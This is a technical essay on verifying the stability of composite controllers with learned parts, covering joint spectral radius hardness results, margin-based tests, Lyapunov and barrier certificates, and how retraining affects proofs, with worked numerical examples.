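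An example from Lee and Lim shows why the step size matters. With one feature equal to 10, g = 0.9 and α = 0.5, ordinary Q-learning multiplies the error by −4 at each update, while projected value iteration multiplies it by 0.9. Computing the target from an older copy of the weights would not help at this step size, because each update would multiply the distance to the fixed target by −49. The updates approach the target only if α is below 0.02.

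Lee (2026), in *Geometrically Averaged Hard Target Updates for Linear Q-Learning*, averages hard target updates over all interval lengths, giving an interval of m updates the weight (1 − λ)λ^(m−1). The method converges for λ near 0 if the modes of ordinary linear Q-learning have a joint spectral radius ρ below 1, and for λ near 1 if projected value iteration meets the corresponding condition.

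## What the hardness results imply for controllers with learned parts

A composite controller consists of several controllers and a rule that decides which one acts. Suppose one of them is a neural network or another learned policy, and another is a conventional backup. The hardness results seem to support the following argument:

1. Handovers between the controllers may come in any order.
2. The closed loops are linear, and the engineers know their matrices exactly.
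3. Verification must give a correct yes or no in every case.
4. Worst-case complexity predicts the cost of the case at hand.
5. The engineers cannot redesign the controllers.

Therefore, nobody can verify composite controllers with learned parts.

This conclusion is too strong even if all five premises hold. Deciding stability is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no fast method gives the right answer for every composite controller. A slow method might still do so, and a fast one might work for the systems a particular company builds. The undecidability theorem does not rule out either kind of method, because it concerns whether ρ is at most 1, while stability requires ρ below 1.

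The hard cases occur among composite controllers. If a plant has as many independent inputs as state variables, a suitable gain matrix exists for any desired closed-loop matrix, so for any SAT formula, two linear controllers can produce the pair of matrices that encodes it. If the plant has only one input, any two of its closed-loop matrices differ by a matrix of rank at most one. The difference between the two matrices in the SAT reduction generally has higher rank, so the proof does not cover such plants.

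### The order of handovers and the model

Engineers often write the switching rule themselves, so they can weaken the assumption of arbitrary switching by making each controller act for a minimum time. They have less freedom if a fault or a human operator triggers the handover, since a backup that has to wait may act too late. Restricting the switching also does not make stability easier to decide in general, because arbitrary switching is a special case of restricted switching.

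The second premise rarely holds for learned parts. Most neural networks are not linear, and engineers often know the closed loop only from measurements. But dropping the premise makes verification harder in general. Stability is undecidable for loops with ReLU networks and for predictive controllers. Löfberg shows that the problem remains undecidable even for predictive controllers that keep the state inside a fixed box.

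Small errors in linear modes are easier to handle. *An explicit Lipschitz constant for the joint spectral radius* (Kozyakin, 2009) gives a number ν, computable from the matrices, such that errors of norm at most δ change the joint spectral radius ρ by at most νδ. For a system with n state variables, fix any whole number p ≥ n − 1. For each vector x of length 1, form the convex hull of the states reachable from x in at most p steps and their negatives. Let χ be the radius of the largest ball centred at zero that fits inside all of these hulls. If no mode has norm above 1, then ν = 1/χ.

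For the running pair at a = 0.6 and p = 1, χ is 0.287 and ν is 3.48. Since ρ is 0.971, the system stays stable for all errors up to 0.0083. If the modes share an invariant subspace, a vector x in that subspace never leaves it, so χ is zero and the formula gives no bound.

### Verification with a margin

The third premise requires a correct answer even when ρ is exactly 1 or extremely close to it. Suppose engineers instead require some margin ε, such as 1%. A test then has to accept every system with ρ below 1 − ε and reject every system with ρ of 1 or more, but it can give either answer for systems in between.

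The two-sided search can meet this requirement if it rejects a system once a lower bound on ρ exceeds 1 − ε, rather than 1. The search then always ends, because eventually either an upper bound falls below 1 or a lower bound exceeds 1 − ε. It also never accepts an unstable system.

The new search works even for the counterexample of Hare and colleagues, scaled so that ρ = 1, where the original search runs forever. Alternating the two modes gives a rate of 0.994 per step, so with a 1% margin the new search rejects the pair at products of length 2.

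Because of the margin, the test may reject a stable system. With a margin of 5%, for example, it may either accept or reject the running pair at a = 0.6. The search rejects the pair at length 2 if it uses the largest row sum as its norm, and accepts it at length 1 if it uses the Euclidean norm.

For two modes and a fixed margin, the method of Blondel and Nesterov takes polynomial time. But if the margin must shrink as the systems grow, as it does in the SAT reduction, the problem is NP-hard. There is little reason to require such a small margin for a real machine, because errors in the measured matrices can easily change ρ by more than that.

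### Worst cases and actual systems

A 2009 remark by Jungers counts against the fourth premise. He said he knew of no practical problem left unsolved because ρ was too hard to compute. He added that approximation algorithms had been remarkably accurate in some of the applications in his book, and he called the hardness proofs "somewhat artificial". The book's applications were wavelets, codes, combinatorics on words and sensor networks, so the remark is weak evidence about large learned controllers.

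Composite controllers can be much larger, because connecting subsystems adds their numbers of state variables but multiplies their numbers of modes. Ten coupled subsystems, each with four state variables and a choice of two controllers, have 40 state variables and 1,024 modes. A single quadratic Lyapunov function for this system has 820 unknown coefficients and must satisfy 1,024 matrix inequalities. If no such function exists, a graph with one function per mode has about 840,000 unknowns and more than a million inequalities.

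Published tests of new methods often use far smaller systems, such as those with 2×2 modes in *Iterative graph lifting for automatic design of path-complete stability certificates*. The paper also mentions a rival method that uses a logic solver to find very compact graphs. For a system with five 2×2 modes, that method took more than 300 seconds, while the standard De Bruijn graphs took less than one second.

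Checking a certificate from an outside supplier can also take a lot of computation. The recipient has to check the inequalities and confirm that the graph is path-complete. Deciding whether a graph is path-complete is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Graphs built by splitting nodes do not need this second check.

Exact verification of neural controllers is also difficult to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks, as *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) notes. Engineers cannot tell from NP-hardness whether their own system will be difficult to verify, and usually the only way to find out is to run the verification tools.

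### Designing the certificate together with the controllers

If engineers can still choose the controllers, they can look for controllers that come with a proof. Suppose the plant is x(t+1) = F x(t) + G u(t), and they want several gain matrices K_i whose closed loops share one quadratic Lyapunov function. The condition for this contains products of the unknown gains and the unknown function. Blanchini, Miani and Mesquine, in *A separation principle for linear switching systems*, use a standard substitution to remove these products. With a positive-definite matrix P and U_i = K_i P, the condition is that

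[P (FP + GU_i)ᵀ; FP + GU_i P]

is positive definite for every i. This is linear in P and U_i, so one semidefinite program finds all the gains, K_i = U_i P⁻¹, along with the Lyapunov function xᵀP⁻¹x. The method also works if the plant itself switches between known configurations, with a different F and G for each. It misses systems that are stable but have no quadratic Lyapunov function.

Engineers can sometimes make a switched system stable by keeping its controllers and changing only how they implement them. Blanchini and colleagues cite an earlier theorem about a single linear plant and a family of linear controllers, each of which stabilises the plant on its own. By this theorem, engineers can always implement the controllers so that the system is stable under arbitrary switching. Each controller keeps its original response when it runs alone, but it may need extra memory.

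For the running pair, the extra memory can consist of two vectors. The first, z, is a simulation of the plant that receives the same inputs, so z(t+1) = a·z(t) + u(t). The error e = x − z then shrinks by the factor a at every step, whichever controller acts. The second vector, w, follows

w(t+1) = a·M_i w(t) + K_i e(t), with the input u(t) = K_i (w(t) + e(t)),

while controller i acts. If w equals z, the input is K_i x, as in the original design, and w stays equal to z until the next handover.

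When the task controller hands over to the backup, the software halves the first coordinate of w and doubles the second. When control returns, it does the reverse. To see why this helps, measure w by √(w1²/4 + w2²) under the task controller and by √(w1² + w2²/4) under the backup. A handover does not change the measured length. Apart from the contribution of e, which fades, each step at a = 0.65 shrinks it by a factor of at most 0.833. So w tends to zero, and so do the input and the plant's state. The original pair is unstable at a = 0.65, but this version is stable for any order of handovers. (The factor of two works for a up to 0.78, and larger factors work closer to 1.)

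Just after a handover, w no longer equals z, so the new design's input differs from what the original controller would have produced. The difference between w and z shrinks by the factor a at each step. The software must also identify immediately which controller is acting.

In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) train a network controller and a Lyapunov network together for nonlinear plants. Starting both from random weights often fails, so they first train the controller to imitate a standard linear one, then train the Lyapunov network for that controller, and finally train both together. The training penalises every sampled state at which the Lyapunov function does not fall by a chosen margin.

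A checker then divides the region of interest into boxes. For each box, it encodes the networks exactly, replaces the plant with linear upper and lower bounds, and computes an upper bound on the change in the Lyapunov function. If this bound is negative in every box, the function decreases throughout the region. Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested the method on an inverted pendulum and a path-tracking system. They excluded a small neighbourhood of zero, where the decrease becomes too small to check numerically, so their proof does not show that the state converges to zero itself.

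These methods do not help if the engineers cannot alter the controller or if retraining it would cost too much. The fifth premise is therefore most realistic for purchased components and large networks that someone else trained.

### A handover to a learned mode

The running pair at a = 0.6 shows how a proof can allow for a learned part. Suppose the task controller is learned and measurements show that its closed-loop matrix is 0.6·M1 + E, where the error E has norm at most δ. The backup's closed-loop matrix is exactly 0.6·M2.

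Both 0.6·M1 and 0.6·M2 have Euclidean norm 0.971, so the learned mode has norm at most 0.971 + δ. If δ is below 0.029, this bound is below 1, so every step shortens the state and the system is stable under arbitrary switching.

The error does not have to be the same at each step, or even linear. The proof still works if the learned controller takes every state x to within δ|x| of 0.6·M1x. It therefore covers a network that is close to linear, provided this bound has been established for all states, not just those in a test set.

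Looking at two steps at a time gives a better limit on δ. If each controller acts once, the norm of the product is at most 0.971·(0.971 + δ), which is below 1 for δ below 0.0592. Two steps of the backup have norm 0.869, and two steps of the learned mode have norm at most 0.869 + 1.942δ + δ², which is also below 1 in this range. Every pair of steps then shortens the state, so the system is stable.

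No better limit is possible. With δ = 0.06, one possible error is

E = [0.027 0.043; 0.017 0.027].

The learned mode with this error has spectral radius 0.73, so it looks very stable on its own. But alternating it with the backup multiplies some state by 1.0007 every two steps, and this state therefore never converges to zero.

### What retraining does to the proof

Retraining the learned controller changes the closed-loop system, so the old proof covers the new system only if the new mode still satisfies the proof's conditions. Suppose retraining changes the upper right entry of the learned mode from 0.6 to b, giving the matrix [0.6 b; 0 0.6]. Both eigenvalues of this matrix are 0.6 for every b, so checking them or the spectral radius would not detect the change.

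| b after retraining | Euclidean norm of the learned mode | ρ with the backup | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.985 | 0.978 | the old norm still proves stability |
| 0.65 | 1.007 | 0.989 | stable, but a one-step proof needs a new norm |
| 0.70 | 1.045 | 1.006 | unstable |

The old norm proves stability for b below 0.64. For b = 0.65, the norm √(x1² + 1.083·x2²) proves it instead, because in suitable coordinates one mode is the transpose of the other. The margin is 0.011, down from 0.029 before retraining. Above b = 0.683, alternating the two controllers keeps some state from converging to zero, so no norm can prove stability.

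Checking the old norm takes little computation because only the retrained mode needs a new test. If that test fails, the engineers have to search for a new certificate for all the modes together. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) makes such a check a condition for accepting a trained controller. With the controller's weights fixed, a solver has to find a solution to the matrix inequality that proves stability. The guarantee does not depend on how the training algorithm found the weights. If the solver fails, training can resume with a penalty for violating the inequality, but this is not guaranteed to succeed.

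Part of an old guarantee may survive if the change affects only a known region. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) considers systems with random disturbances and certificates that a robot reaches its goal safely with at least some probability p. The certificate is a function C that is at most 1 at the starting states and falls on average along the way, so the probability that it ever rises to a value c is at most 1/c. If C is at least c throughout the changed region, the robot still reaches its goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/c (or p, if that is smaller), whatever happens inside that region. If C is below 1 anywhere in the region, none of the guarantee survives.

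In an example where a warehouse robot uses several learned policies, an obstacle in one room reduced the guarantee for another part of the route from 0.88 to 0.70, with no new training. Lutz and colleagues' experiments needed about a thousandth of the computation of a full new certification. The same reasoning would cover a policy that changes only in a known region, but retraining a network usually changes its output at almost every state.

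### Certificates for the parts and for the whole

None of these replies makes it safe to combine separate certificates without further checks. For the running pair at a = 0.65, the function V1(x) = |x1| + 3|x2| falls by at least 13% at every step of the task controller. V2(x) = 3|x1| + |x2| does the same for the backup. But at the state (1, 0), V1 is 1 and V2 is 3, so a handover there triples the value that has to fall. Eight steps with the same controller are enough to make up for this, since 0.867⁸ is below 1/3. The two certificates therefore prove stability if each controller acts for at least eight steps at a time. (The system is in fact stable with a minimum of three steps, but these two functions cannot show it.)

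Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) encounter the same problem with barrier certificates in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*. A barrier certificate proves that a system never enters an unsafe region. It is a function that is positive at every unsafe state and zero or negative at every starting state. At each step from a safe state, its new value must be at most λ times the old one, for some λ between 0 and 1, so it can never become positive. Even a stable system needs such a certificate, because it can still exceed its safety limits.

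When a new obstacle appears, Lv and colleagues keep the old controller and certificate everywhere except in a box around the obstacle. Inside the box they repair the certificate and, if necessary, the controller. Each certificate can be valid in its own region while the whole system is unsafe, so they also check every possible step into or out of the box. The value of one certificate after the step must be at most λ times the value of the other before it. The method succeeded for all five new obstacles in four test systems, while retraining from scratch failed in most cases. On average, reward was 16.2% lower with the repaired controllers than with the original ones.

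No available tool can decide stability in every case, even when the modes are linear, and no tool can ever do so for feedback loops with ReLU networks. A useful tool therefore needs three possible results: a proof of stability, a switching pattern that prevents convergence, or no answer.

The third result is easy to mistake for the second. If the upper bound computed by Ledesma Martin and Pauli is positive in some box, the Lyapunov function may really rise there, or the linear bounds on the plant may be too loose. Lutz and colleagues likewise treat a search that runs out of time as inconclusive. The retrained running pair at b = 0.65 fails the old test although it is stable. A failed proof can be a good reason not to approve a controller, but showing that the controller is unstable requires a trajectory that does not converge, such as the one from alternating the modes at b = 0.70.
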